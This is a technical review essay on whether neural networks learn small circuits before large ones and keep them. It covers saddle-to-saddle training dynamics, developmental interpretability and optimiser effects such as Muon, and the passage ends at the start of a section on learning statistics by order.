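# Whether neural networks learn small circuits before large ones, and what that implies for interpreting larger models

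## The argument and the concepts it depends on

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study what the internal parts of a neural network do in order to explain how it computes its outputs. Much of their most detailed work is on small models, because a few people can trace the computations in a reasonable time. The models that the public uses are many times larger, so a practical question is how much of a large language model researchers would understand if they fully understood a small one.

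One answer is that training builds small, simple mechanisms before large, complex ones, and later adds to the early mechanisms without removing them. If so, a large model would contain the mechanisms of a small one, along with many more, and an explanation of the small model would stay true of that part of the large one. The argument has no single canonical statement. This version is a reconstruction from parts that different researchers proposed at different times and for different purposes.

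### Networks, training and circuits

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a network that takes in text as a sequence of word fragments called tokens and gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss is a number that measures how wrong those predictions are, and the goal of training is to lower it. The usual method, gradient descent, computes which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats with new text. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training. Researchers can use a series of checkpoints to follow a mechanism as it forms.

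A neuron, the smallest working part of a network, adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. Language models also contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each token, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far and copies information from each in proportion to its share. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the language of a passage. A circuit is a set of components in the network, and the connections between them, that carries out one identifiable computation.

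Researchers find circuits through ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component to see what the model can no longer do. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) went further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training language models in which most weights were zero, then pruning each model down to the part responsible for a simple hand-made task.

Two examples come up often. The first is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later repeats the word "Ada". A head in an early layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to the token marked with "Ada", which is "Lovelace", and raises the probability that "Lovelace" comes next. The second is indirect object identification (IOI), a test task in which the model should complete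 "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have mapped the circuit for this task in detail.

Many of the relevant measurements use Pythia, a suite of open English language models of different sizes with public checkpoints. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Some of the smaller sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, also have nine versions that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices at the start of training. Researchers can therefore compare Pythia models across training time, size, and runs that should be equivalent.

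### Three claims and a conclusion

The order claim is that training builds small circuits before large ones. The retention claim is that circuits that form early are still present and in use at the end of training. The carry-over claim is that larger models contain the mechanisms of smaller ones. If these claims are true, what researchers learn from small models or early checkpoints should still hold inside larger models.

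Order and retention both describe one network over time. Together they support an inference from an early checkpoint of a large model to the finished version of that model. An inference from a small finished model to a large finished one also needs carry-over, the premise that the small model ended up with roughly the mechanisms that the large model built early on. Carry-over does not follow from the other premises.

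Any one of the claims could be false while the others are true. For example, networks might first learn the most common patterns in the data, however many units those patterns take. The order claim would then be false, but models of every size might still learn the common patterns and keep them. Interpretability researchers would lose little besides a way to predict when each circuit forms.

Retention could fail because early mechanisms serve as temporary scaffolding. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper urging the field to study training as a process, describe such a case. Some neurons respond to only one output class, and they once seemed a promising way to understand how a network works. Later experiments showed that these neurons harmed performance and were a remnant of early training, still present at the end. If that pattern were common, early checkpoints would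 be a misleading guide to the finished model. A finished small model and a finished large one might still match, because both would have stopped relying on the same scaffolding.

The argument would be weakened most if carry-over were false. Even if every network grows from small circuits to large ones and keeps them all, a large network might still develop differently from the start, because its extra units allow a solution that the small network had no room for. In that case, studying the small network would teach researchers only about small networks.

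Even if all three claims are true, a large model could contain every mechanism of a small one while most of its abilities come from other mechanisms. Explanations of the small model would then be true of the large one but would leave most of its abilities unexplained.

If automated tools could find the circuits of each new model on demand, nobody would need the argument to extrapolate from an old one. Trott (2025) considers this objection in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* and answers that researchers who had mapped each model separately would still need an account of which models resemble each other, and in what respect. This seems right, though with good enough tools the argument would matter less for saving researchers the work of mapping each model and more for explaining how models are alike.

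### What "small" and "simple" can mean

The claim that networks learn small circuits before large ones depends on what "small" means. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature uses "several inequivalent notions of simplicity", including how much a function oscillates, how sensitive it is to changes in its input, and how many linear pieces it contains. Five other senses of "small" matter more here.

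In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) call a solution simple if a network can express it with few hidden neurons, attention heads or convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an image). The claim that networks learn small circuits before large ones uses this sense of simplicity, with circuit size measured as the number of units a circuit needs. The count depends on what one treats as a unit, since an attention head has far more weights than a neuron.

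**Low-order statistics of the data.** The order of a statistic is the number of variables it considers jointly. For example, how often a word occurs is a first-order statistic, and how often one word follows another is a second-order one. Research that Biderman and colleagues review found that networks fit the average of each class first, then the correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later the higher-order structure. This sense describes the data and does not determine how many units a network will use.

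**Short description.** *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. It scores a solution by the bits needed to describe the rule plus the bits needed to describe the data given the rule. Suppose one rule takes 100 bits and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The short rule gives the smaller total until there are 3,000 examples, after which the long rule does. The theory therefore predicts that learners move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the amount of data grows. In a partly artificial benchmark, the networks' choice of features changed with the amount of data in the same way as an ideal compressor's.

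**Small weight norm.** The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Some training methods push it down, and researchers often read a low norm as a sign of simplicity. It is an unreliable sign, because in many modern networks one can rescale the weights and leave the function almost unchanged. Das and colleagues also found that, in image classifiers trained by plain gradient descent with small steps, networks that started with larger weights finished with larger weights, while other optimisers brought networks with different starting weights towards a common range. The norm therefore reflects how the network was trained as well as the mechanism it learned.

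The **local learning coefficient** comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe founded. It describes how fast the region of nearby weight settings with almost the same loss as a trained network shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Slow shrinkage means a low coefficient and, in this sense, a simple solution. The theory favors regions of weight space with lower values of roughly *nL* + λ log *n*, where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* the loss in the region and λ the coefficient. With little data, the λ term counts for more, so a simple but inaccurate region can rank above a more accurate one. As *n* grows, the loss term dominates.

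The compression theory and singular learning theory are therefore similar in that both favor a more complex solution only when it fits the data better by enough to outweigh its added complexity. But both theories are about the amount of data, while the claim that networks learn small circuits before large ones is about time within a single training run. When a model sees each text only once, more steps do mean more data, so the link is plausible, but it still has to be established.

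A task called sparse parity is simple by description length and by unit count, but not in every sense. The input is a string of *D* bits, and the label depends only on whether a hidden set of *k* of them contains an odd number of ones. With 50 bits and a hidden set of three, there are 19,600 possible sets, so about 14 bits are enough to specify the right one. A network that already has the answer needs very few units, and Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) point out in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that the number depends on *k* and not on *D*.

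Judged by the statistics of the data, the parity rule is as complex as a rule on three bits can be, because the label remains at even odds until all three hidden bits are known. Singh and colleagues analyse how hard the rule is to learn when the hidden set is unknown. They measure a network's effective width, which is the number of distinct responses among its neurons rather than the number of neurons. Let *D* be the length of the string and *k* the number of hidden bits. In an idealised two-layer network, the hidden set can be detected in the gradient only when the effective width multiplied by the number of samples reaches about *D* to the power *k* − 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. With three hidden bits, doubling the length of the string therefore quadruples the required product. A narrow network can still learn the task, but it needs a far more precise gradient, and so more data.

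A network trained on both sparse parity and a task whose answer correlates with individual input bits would probably learn the second task first, even if that task required more units. Anyone who claims that networks learn small circuits before large ones has to specify which sense of "small" they mean and account for small circuits that are hard to find.

### The same algorithm or the same components

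Retention and carry-over both refer to mechanisms being "the same", which can mean the same algorithm or the same components. A network keeps the same algorithm if it still solves a task by the same steps, and the same components if the same heads and neurons still carry out those steps.

Trott makes finer distinctions, listing five ways in which parts of two models may match: their function, when they appear in training, their position in the network, their relations to other parts, and the region of weight space they occupy. Trott regards only the match in function as strictly necessary. A head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 5 of layer 3 to have the same function in two models.

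The same paper includes a small demonstration with heads that attend to the preceding token. Across random seeds of the same Pythia model, these heads appeared at nearly the same time, after about a thousand training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location varied more, and in the 14-million-weight model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. The study measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to predictions, so it shows that they match in behaviour and timing but only suggests that they match in function.

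In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) found something similar within a single training run. Individual components of the IOI circuit changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Biderman and colleagues conclude that statements like "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" are at the wrong level of abstraction because they describe an implementation detail.

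This gives retention a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, a circuit diagram from an early checkpoint still identifies the right heads at the end of training. On the weak reading, the heads change, but the diagram still describes the steps correctly. The weak reading is enough for someone who wants to know how models solve a task, but someone who wants to switch off or monitor a mechanism would have to locate its components again in every model and perhaps at every checkpoint.

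### Where the parts come from

The oldest idea in the argument is universality, which comes from early work on circuits in image models. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) quotes a 2020 account by Olah and colleagues. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features and recognise its entries in one model after another. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". They also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons transfer and others do not. The carry-over claim developed from universality, which is a broader idea and does not itself concern training or model size.

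In the 2023 essay, which he describes as speculative, Olah suggests that a network may need to learn simpler circuits before it can learn a very complex one. He imagines a graph showing which circuits depend on which others, how much capacity each takes up and how much each lowers the loss. He suggests that such a graph might explain both the course of learning and the steady gains from scale. This claim about order differs from the one about unit counts, because a prerequisite has to come first whether it is small or not.

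In 2022, after experiments with small transformers on toy tasks, Neel Nanda used the term "phase change" for a pattern in which the loss on some skill stays nearly flat, drops quickly and levels off. In a model learning to add five-digit numbers, the loss on each of the six digits of the answer dropped separately. Nanda suggested that the smooth loss curve of a large model might be the sum of many such drops, one for each circuit, at different moments. If so, a model acquires its abilities in pieces, and one can ask in what order. The addition experiment only weakly supports an order by circuit size. The order in which the model learned the digits varied from run to run, although the first two digits of the answer tended to come early.

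*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post from a 2023 research programme, comes closest to stating both that networks learn small circuits first and that they keep them. It describes training as a greedy search that finds one circuit, keeps it, and then looks for the next. Its argument is that guessing 20 parameters correctly at once is far harder than guessing 10 and then another 10. If each parameter were a yes-or-no choice, there would be about a million combinations to try in the first case and about two thousand in the second. Training should therefore favour collections of shallow circuits, each of which lowers the loss by itself, over a single algorithm that works only when complete, even if the single algorithm is shorter to describe.

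The post qualifies both claims. When a network runs short of capacity, new circuits may overwrite old ones. The large circuits mostly survived to the end in small models and in models that had not finished training. In the modular-addition network the post examined, circuits often formed in pairs or triples, which would be unlikely if the search picked up one circuit at a time.

### Developmental interpretability

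*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) set out the most organised attempt to study networks through their history. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of watching structure form was not new. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, had already made much the same proposal, and later told Quanta Magazine (2025) that people who do not know where a model came from cannot know why anything in it works. The 2023 agenda added the phase transition as its unit of analysis and a mathematical theory to go with it.

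The plan was to understand a network by studying the transitions it goes through during training, one at a time. Hoogland and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing transitions. First, researchers had already observed some, such as the formation of induction heads, and there were proposals that they are widespread. Michaud's quanta model of scaling treats learning as the acquisition of discrete pieces, and Nanda had conjectured that "phase changes are everywhere". Second, transitions are easy to spot because measurable quantities change sharply. Third, they are good candidates for universality, meaning that different networks may share them, just as the organs of different mice fit together in the same way.

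*Towards Developmental Interpretability* compares the record of a network's transitions to the derivation of a computer program from basic rules, in a branch of logic where the program and its derivation are effectively the same thing. The analogy depends on a strong form of retention, because the history of a network's construction describes the finished network only if the steps are still present in it.

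The article also concedes a gap in the theory behind the agenda. Singular learning theory describes jumps in a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over all possible weights, whereas a training run follows a single path through those weights. Physics likewise has no notion of a phase transition in a single particle. The article conjectures that most of the sudden changes seen in training are still transitions in the theory's sense, because the same loss landscape governs both the posterior and training. In a review posted under the article, Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in its field, but she counted the relation between the posterior and training among the theory's missing pieces and doubted that transitions deserve the central place.

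The first stage of the plan, set for six months, was to test networks whose final circuits researchers already knew. They would detect the transitions, study the network at each one, and compare the results with the structure at the end of training, which would test retention directly. Timaeus, the group behind the agenda, has since broadened its aim. *Timaeus in 2024* describes a programme that uses singular learning theory to connect patterns in the training data, through the shape of the loss landscape, to the model's behaviour.

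The agenda listed four ways it could fail, which also apply to the wider argument. Transitions might be too rare, with induction heads an exception and nearly everything else growing gradually. They might be so frequent that nobody could sort the important ones from the rest. Each might involve most of the network, so every step would require interpreting the whole model again. The agenda described this as less likely, because other work had shown that networks can learn well while changing only in a small number of directions. Finally, the structures might form in clear steps and stay in place, but be so isolated from one another that understanding each one would not be enough to understand the model.

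## Why gradient descent can add units one at a time, and when it does not

For a few very simple networks, researchers can calculate exactly whether training builds structure in steps. The best understood is the two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights to get the values of the hidden neurons, then multiplies those by a second matrix to get the output. The neurons apply no non-linear function, so a single matrix could compute anything the two compute together. Training two matrices is more complicated than training one, because the gradient for a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other. That dependence is enough to produce long plateaus in the loss, each followed by a sudden drop.

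### Strong components before weak ones

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the equations for this kind of training. They assumed the inputs are uncorrelated and all vary by the same amount. The relation between inputs and outputs then separates into components, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern. A component's strength, *s*, measures how closely the two patterns go together across the data. In a data set about living things, a strong component might separate plants from animals, and a weak one might separate robins from canaries. One hidden neuron can represent one component.

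Let *a* be the size that a component has reached in the network, which is the product of its weights in the two layers. Under gradient descent with very small steps, *a* grows at the rate 2*a*(*s* − *a*), with time in units that absorb the learning rate. The factor *s* − *a* is the remaining error, so growth stops when *a* reaches *s*. The factor *a* is there because each layer's gradient includes the other layer's weight as a multiplier, which means that a component that is almost absent barely grows. From a small start *a*₀, the component follows an S-shaped curve and reaches half its final size at time

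ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1) / (2*s*).

With *a*₀ = 0.001, a component of strength 4 takes about 1.04 units of time and a component of strength 1 takes about 3.45. The logarithms are similar (8.3 and 6.9), so the difference in time comes mostly from dividing by 2*s*. By time 1.6, the stronger component has reached 99% of its final size and the weaker one 2.4%. For a while after that, the network computes almost exactly what a network with one hidden neuron would, and its loss hardly changes.

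The solution also assumes that the components start out separate, so that each grows without affecting the others. To check how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks from small random weights on 32 inputs, whose 1,000 output features came from a branching tree. The predicted curves matched the results reasonably well. They also roughly fitted a network whose neurons applied tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, though Saxe and colleagues expected this agreement to depend on the problem.

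According to the same paper, a network with *N* hidden neurons, too few for the data, settles on the *N* strongest components because every other resting point is unstable. A network with one hidden neuron would finish with the component of strength 4, which is also all that a wider network has learned when it reaches its first long plateau. So for linear networks, a finished small model matches an early checkpoint of a large one, as the carry-over claim requires.

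### From one saddle point to the next

Zhang and colleagues looked for a mechanism that would explain such stages in many kinds of network. They treat a layer as a sum of contributions from interchangeable units (neurons, kernels or heads) and measure simplicity by counting those units. Their explanation starts with the parameter values at which training can stall.

Suppose a network with one unit has finished training. Its gradient is zero, although its loss may still be high because one unit cannot fit the data. According to the embedding theorem, every wider network of the same design has weight settings that compute the same function and also have zero gradient. The proof constructs these settings. One way is to add a unit whose weights are all zero. Another is to copy an existing unit and split its outgoing weight between the original and the copy, for example 70% and 30%. Either way,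 the output stays the same, and each gradient in the wide network is equal or proportional to a gradient in the narrow one, so it is also zero. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari discovered these two constructions in 2000. Zhang and colleagues added others for linear units and for ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and the total itself otherwise.

In the wide network, such a resting point is usually a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss, because the network's extra unit could reduce the error. The theorem applies repeatedly, so the resting points of a one-unit network reappear in a two-unit network, whose resting points reappear in a three-unit network, and so on. It also covers deep networks.

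An invariant manifold is a region of weight space that training never leaves once it is exactly inside. If two neurons have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and remain identical, so the pair acts as one neuron. A unit with zero weights stays at zero, and two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. Each of these cases reduces the network's effective number of units by one. A network of 100 ReLU neurons whose weights are all proportional to one another behaves like a network of one neuron for the rest of training.

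Together, these results provide a path between saddle points. When a wide network is at a saddle point where it effectively has one unit, a small push in the right direction breaks one of the coincidences and puts the network on a manifold where it effectively has two units. Training cannot move the network off that manifold, so the network moves along it until it stops at a point that a two-unit network could also have reached. The loss stays flat while the network is near a saddle point and drops as it travels to the next one.

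Random starting weights never produce exact coincidences, so this path matters only if real training runs stay close to it. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why they might, one that depends on the data and one that depends on the starting weights.

When a unit's contribution is proportional to its incoming weights, as in linear networks, the data cause units to be added one at a time. While all the weights are small, those along a component of the data with strength *s* grow in proportion to *e* to the power *st*. If the weights start at size ε, then by the time those for the strongest component, with strength *s*₁, reach about one, those for the next, with strength *s*₂, have reached only about ε to the power 1 − *s*₂/*s*₁. With strengths of 4 and 1 and starting weights of 0.001, that is about 0.006. By then all the hidden neurons have nearly proportional weights, so the network is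 close to the manifold where it behaves like a single neuron. When Zhang and colleagues gave every component the same strength, all the plateaus except the initial one vanished. Adding neurons made little difference.

Differences in starting weights make units grow one at a time when each unit's contribution depends on a product of two incoming weights. One example is linear attention, a simplified form of attention in which each head multiplies its "key" weights by its "query" weights. Growth is then faster than exponential. In the simplest version, a weight *v* grows at the rate *v*². If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.008, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at 0.038, so a 25% lead has grown to a factor of 26. Chance differences between heads are enough to separate them in this way, so plateaus remained in linear attention even when all the components had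 the same strength. Adding heads made the plateaus shorter, because with more random draws the largest starting values lie closer together.

Zhang and colleagues note that the two causes also produce different structures. When the data cause the separation, every neuron in the layer carries part of each component, so the "unit" that training adds is a direction spread across the whole layer. When the starting weights cause it, one head learns the new component while the unused heads' weights stay near zero. A researcher looking for the circuit could find it in a particular head in linear attention, but not in any particular neuron in a linear network.

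The stages also appear with real images. Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell apart two handwritten digits. The loss fell in two abrupt drops, and one more component grew in the first layer's weights during each drop. The plateau between the drops was longer for digits that are hard to distinguish. In the linear network, the strength that governs the plateau's length was 1.38 for the harder pair, 3 and 5, and 3.90 for 0 and 1.

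### How much of the theory has a proof

The general theorems cover realistic architectures, but they only show which stationary points and paths exist. The evidence that training follows those paths comes from much simpler networks, and some of it is heuristic.

| Step in the argument | Support | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow network's resting points survive in any wider one | Proof | Networks of any depth |
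| A wide network that exactly mimics a narrow one continues to do so | Proof | Networks of any depth |
| From small weights, one component or one unit outgrows the rest | Derivation from simplified equations | Two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units |
| The same thing happens again at each later saddle point | Heuristic argument and simulations | Two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units |
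| Training visits the whole sequence of saddle points | Proof | Diagonal linear networks, in the limit of very small starting weights |

A diagonal linear network is even simpler than the network Saxe and colleagues studied, because each input has its own separate chain of weights. For fully connected linear networks, researchers have derived the full sequence under assumptions like those of Saxe and colleagues, with uncorrelated inputs and components that start out separate. Without those assumptions, researchers understand the approach to the first saddle point after the start well, but not the approach to later ones.

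Deep non-linear networks are harder still to analyse. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) studied how such a network leaves the saddle point where all its weights are zero. They proved that along the fastest way out, one component dominates the weights of each later layer. The guaranteed dominance grows only with the fourth root of the layer's position, so it doubles for a layer sixteen times further from the input. The early layers can be more complex, and they constructed a small data set for which the first layer needs two components from the outset. They conjecture that deep ReLU networks then visit further saddle points of increasing complexity.

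*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) studies training near a later saddle point, where some neurons are in use and the others have weights near zero. It proves that a network starting close enough to such a point stays near it for a long time. During that time, the small weights stay small, but their direction converges. In the paper's experiments, the network then escaped, brought new neurons into use and approached another saddle point. The paper describes it as an open problem to prove this for the whole course of training in deeper networks.

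For some networks the theory predicts only the first stage. A tanh neuron is nearly linear when its input is small, so a tanh network also starts by growing a single component. But tanh neurons with proportional weights do not stay proportional as the weights grow, so no invariant manifold leads the network to the next saddle point. Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks do not generally move from saddle to saddle.

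It is also unclear which layer of a transformer would gain a unit at each stage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with skip connections, which let information bypass a layer, might start using whole layers one after another. In their simulations of four-layer networks, layers that a skip connection could bypass stayed near zero while the others learned.

### Support for order, but not for retention

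This theory is the strongest formal support for the claim that networks learn small circuits before large ones, because the theory and the claim both measure size in units. The theory also derives this order from how gradient descent works, for units as different as neurons and attention heads, whereas other accounts assume that networks prefer simple functions.

The network's effective number of units goes up in stages, but this does not mean that the smaller of two separate circuits forms first. Suppose that one task consists of two components of strength 4 and another of a single component of strength 1. The first task needs two hidden neurons and the second needs one. By the formula above, both components of the first task reach half their size at time 1.04, while the second task's component does not reach half its size until 3.45. Training finishes the larger circuit first because its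 parts are stronger.

Strength in this sense is a property of the data and has no fixed relation to the number of units a computation needs. The sparse parity rule needs few units, but it would have a strength of zero in a linear network because no single input bit correlates with the answer. The theory therefore supports the claim that networks learn small circuits before large ones when the circuits' parts each reduce the loss separately and are about equally strong. For other circuits, the order depends on how strong their parts are and how easily gradient descent finds them.

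The theory does not show that what a network learns first stays in place as it learns more. In the solution of Saxe and colleagues, a component that reaches full strength stays there, but only because they assumed that the components never affect one another. In general, the units at a saddle point have the best weights they can have while no other unit is contributing. When a new unit grows, the remaining errors change, so the gradients for the old units are no longer zero and their weights change too.

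A small example shows how far a neuron can move when a second one is added. Suppose the inputs are points spread evenly in all directions on a map, and the correct output is the sum of two ReLU neurons, one that responds to how far east a point is and one that responds to how far north it is. A network with a single neuron does best if that neuron responds to how far north-east a point is. But a network that fits the data perfectly with two neurons must have one for east and one for north, so neither of them does what the single neuron did.

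Bantzis and colleagues describe such a process in shallow networks. Groups of neurons that act as one can split in two at a later saddle point, and training can go poorly if they don't split. The embedding theorem allows such splits because it guarantees only that the narrow network's solution is a resting point in the wide network, and training leaves that point. Kumar and Haupt also designed a training method that imitates this process by adding a few neurons at a time. It trains the enlarged network again after each addition, so the earlier neurons can still change.

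### Large starting weights

The stages appear only if the starting weights are close to a manifold where the network is effectively narrow. Small random weights meet this condition because they are close to zero, but large random weights almost never do.

According to the formula for the linear network, if *a*₀ is 0.1 instead of 0.001, the two components reach half their final size at times 0.46 and 1.10. When the stronger component reaches half its final size, the weaker one is already at 22% of its own, compared with 0.8% when *a*₀ is 0.001. The two periods of growth overlap, and the plateau between them mostly disappears.

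With still larger initial weights, a wide network enters the lazy, or kernel, regime. Each weight moves only slightly from its starting value, the output changes almost linearly with the weights, and the loss falls smoothly without stages. The network still fits some patterns faster than others, but it does not pass through functions that a narrower network could compute, so the order in which it learns them is unrelated to circuit size. Bantzis and colleagues also point out that a network in this regime cannot learn some functions that it can learn from smaller initial weights.

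The transition is gradual. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, starting weights of intermediate size gave less distinct plateaus, but the solutions still generally became more complex over time. The structure of the starting weights also matters. Linear networks with large starting weights made up almost entirely of a few components also learned in stages, but their loss fell immediately, before the first plateau. It is unclear from the theory where a typical language model's starting weights fall between these extremes.

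### Optimisers that remove the order

Even with small starting weights, the order depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Plain gradient descent takes larger steps along stronger components. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes this difference by setting all the components of a weight matrix's gradient to the same size before each update. They developed it for speed, and it spends much less time near saddle points than gradient descent does.

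Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, worked out how this affects the order of learning, building partly on an earlier proof by Vasudeva and colleagues. They analysed spectral gradient descent, a simplified version of Muon that leaves out the averaging over past gradients. In a two-layer linear network, the weights for every component grow at the same constant speed in both layers. A component's size is the product of these weights, so at time *t* it equals *t*², until it reaches the component's strength *s* and stops growing. Each component therefore finishes at time √*s*.

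In the example above, the component of strength 1 finishes at time 1, before the component of strength 4, which finishes at time 2. (The units of time differ from those for gradient descent, so only the order is comparable.) At time 1 both components have size 1, so the weaker one is complete and the stronger one is a quarter complete. No network with a single hidden neuron could compute that function. An early checkpoint of this network would therefore look nothing like a finished smaller network, whereas under gradient descent the two match.

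Rhee, Simon and Karkada, a separate group, reached the same result in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (2026). They found that all the main components grow at the same rate, the smaller ones finish first, and training passes through no saddle points. They supported this with calculations and simulations but not full proofs.

Under gradient descent, a linear attention layer learns one head at a time, and how long each head takes depends on the data and on that head's starting weights. Dragutinović and colleagues showed that spectral gradient descent removes this order too. All the heads grow together, and their starting weights no longer affect how long they take. This result assumes that each head starts aligned with a different component of the data, but the heads also grew together in simulations without this assumption.

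### What the Muon experiments found

Dragutinović and colleagues then tested whether losing the order has practical consequences. In one experiment, they used the full version of Muon to train a small image network on handwritten digits. Each training image also contained one bright pixel whose position indicated the correct answer. To find out which cue the network used, they tested it on images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the one shown. A network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small random batches of data, relied almost entirely on the digit for much of its training. The network trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier and eventually relied on it more than on the digit.

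Learning the strongest pattern first helps only when that pattern is the right one. In a version of this test where Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger cue and SGD favoured it. Muon did better because it learned both cues at once.

Another experiment tested whether a network learns one shared circuit or many separate ones. The network had seven kinds of input, seven kinds of output and one shared hidden layer. The task was always to turn each of four numbers into a particular vector, but each kind of input encoded the numbers differently. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output. With SGD, the network also gave correct answers for the other 35, and its hidden layer used about four components, one for each number. With spectral gradient descent, it memorised the training combinations separately, fitting them perfectly but failing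 on the rest, and its hidden layer used many more components.

In the third experiment, a transformer with two layers and two attention heads in each learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The model trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, almost as well as in steps of 2, but the model trained with Muon could not. The SGD model relied more on one head, while the Muon model used both heads about equally.

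These results concern which mechanisms a network learns, as well as the order in which circuits form. In the shared-layer experiment, two networks of the same size, with the same data and equally good training performance, learned different mechanisms because their optimisers differed. A researcher applying an explanation of a small model to a large one would therefore need to check that both were trained with similar methods.

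However, the experiments are very small, each taking minutes on one graphics processor, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open what happens in large models. They also note that nobody yet knows how to train large language models with SGD, which becomes unstable at that scale, so a direct comparison is not yet possible.

### Muon in large models and the effect of noise

Several large open-weight models from Chinese companies use Muon. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes training Kimi K2 with Muon, which had substantially outperformed AdamW, a variant of the widely used optimiser Adam, in earlier experiments using the same amount of computation. NVIDIA names GLM-5 as another example. The *DeepSeek V4* report cites faster and more stable training as the reasons for adopting Muon.

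The Pythia models used Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Adam therefore differs from both the plain gradient descent in the theory and the Muon optimizer used to train Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4. A learning order seen in Pythia might be absent from those two models, even if the theory correctly describes networks trained by gradient descent.

Muon may not remove the order completely. The analyses above assume that each step uses the exact gradient over all the data, but real training estimates it from a batch of examples. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* that the noise in these estimates can bring back the tendency to learn strong components first.

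The simplified Muon moves each component up or down by a fixed amount, depending only on the sign of its gradient. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the step goes the right way about 54% of the time, and the average movement is 0.08 of a full step. If the true gradient is 0.2, these figures rise to about 58% and 0.16. Doubling the gradient doubles the average movement, much as it would under gradient descent, so stronger components again move faster than weaker ones.

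The order that returns is weaker than under gradient descent. When the noise is large, Jacobs and Burkholz's equation for a two-layer network gives a growth rate of √*a* (*s* − *a*). Starting from 0.001, the components of strength 4 and 1 reach half their final size at times of about 0.87 and 1.70. When the stronger one is half grown, the weaker one is at 19% of its final size, compared with 0.8% under gradient descent. Adding layers increases the separation, and as the number of layers grows, the equation approaches the one for gradient descent in a two-layer network.

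Jacobs and Burkholz also trained larger models with Muon and measured their effective rank, which is roughly the number of components that contribute substantially to the weights. In an image-classifying transformer, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank. In the part of the attention layers that determines where the model attends, the rank rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. In a language model with 162 million weights, trained on 3.2 billion tokens, the effect was in the same direction but very small. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6%, or by 0.3% when they increased the learning rate in proportion.

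Both measurements fit the idea that noise favours simpler solutions, but they describe finished models, so they do not show the order in which the language model learned anything. The largest training runs also use much bigger batches, which average out more of the noise, so the small-to-large order may return only partly in the models where it would matter most.

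## From word frequencies to longer contexts: the order in which models pick up statistics

Real training data are not already divided into components of known strength. To test the sequence in which realistic networks learn, researchers usually classify the data's statistics by order, which is the number of variables a statistic involves jointly. Statistics of order three or more are called higher-order. In text, a single word is a unigram, two adjacent words are a bigram, three are a trigram, and *n* are an n-gram.

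In the sentence "the dog chased the cat and the cat hid", "the" accounts for three of the nine words, so a unigram model gives it a probability of one third at every position. A bigram model predicts each word from the one before it. After "the", it gives "cat" a probability of two thirds and "dog" one third. After "cat", it gives "and" and "hid" one half each. A trigram model, which uses the previous two words, does no better after "cat", because "the" comes before "cat" both times. Predicting "hid" with certainty requires at least a 4-gram model, which uses the previous three words, "and the cat".

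For a class of images, the first-order statistics are the average value of each pixel, and the second-order statistics include covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together.

### Means first, then covariances

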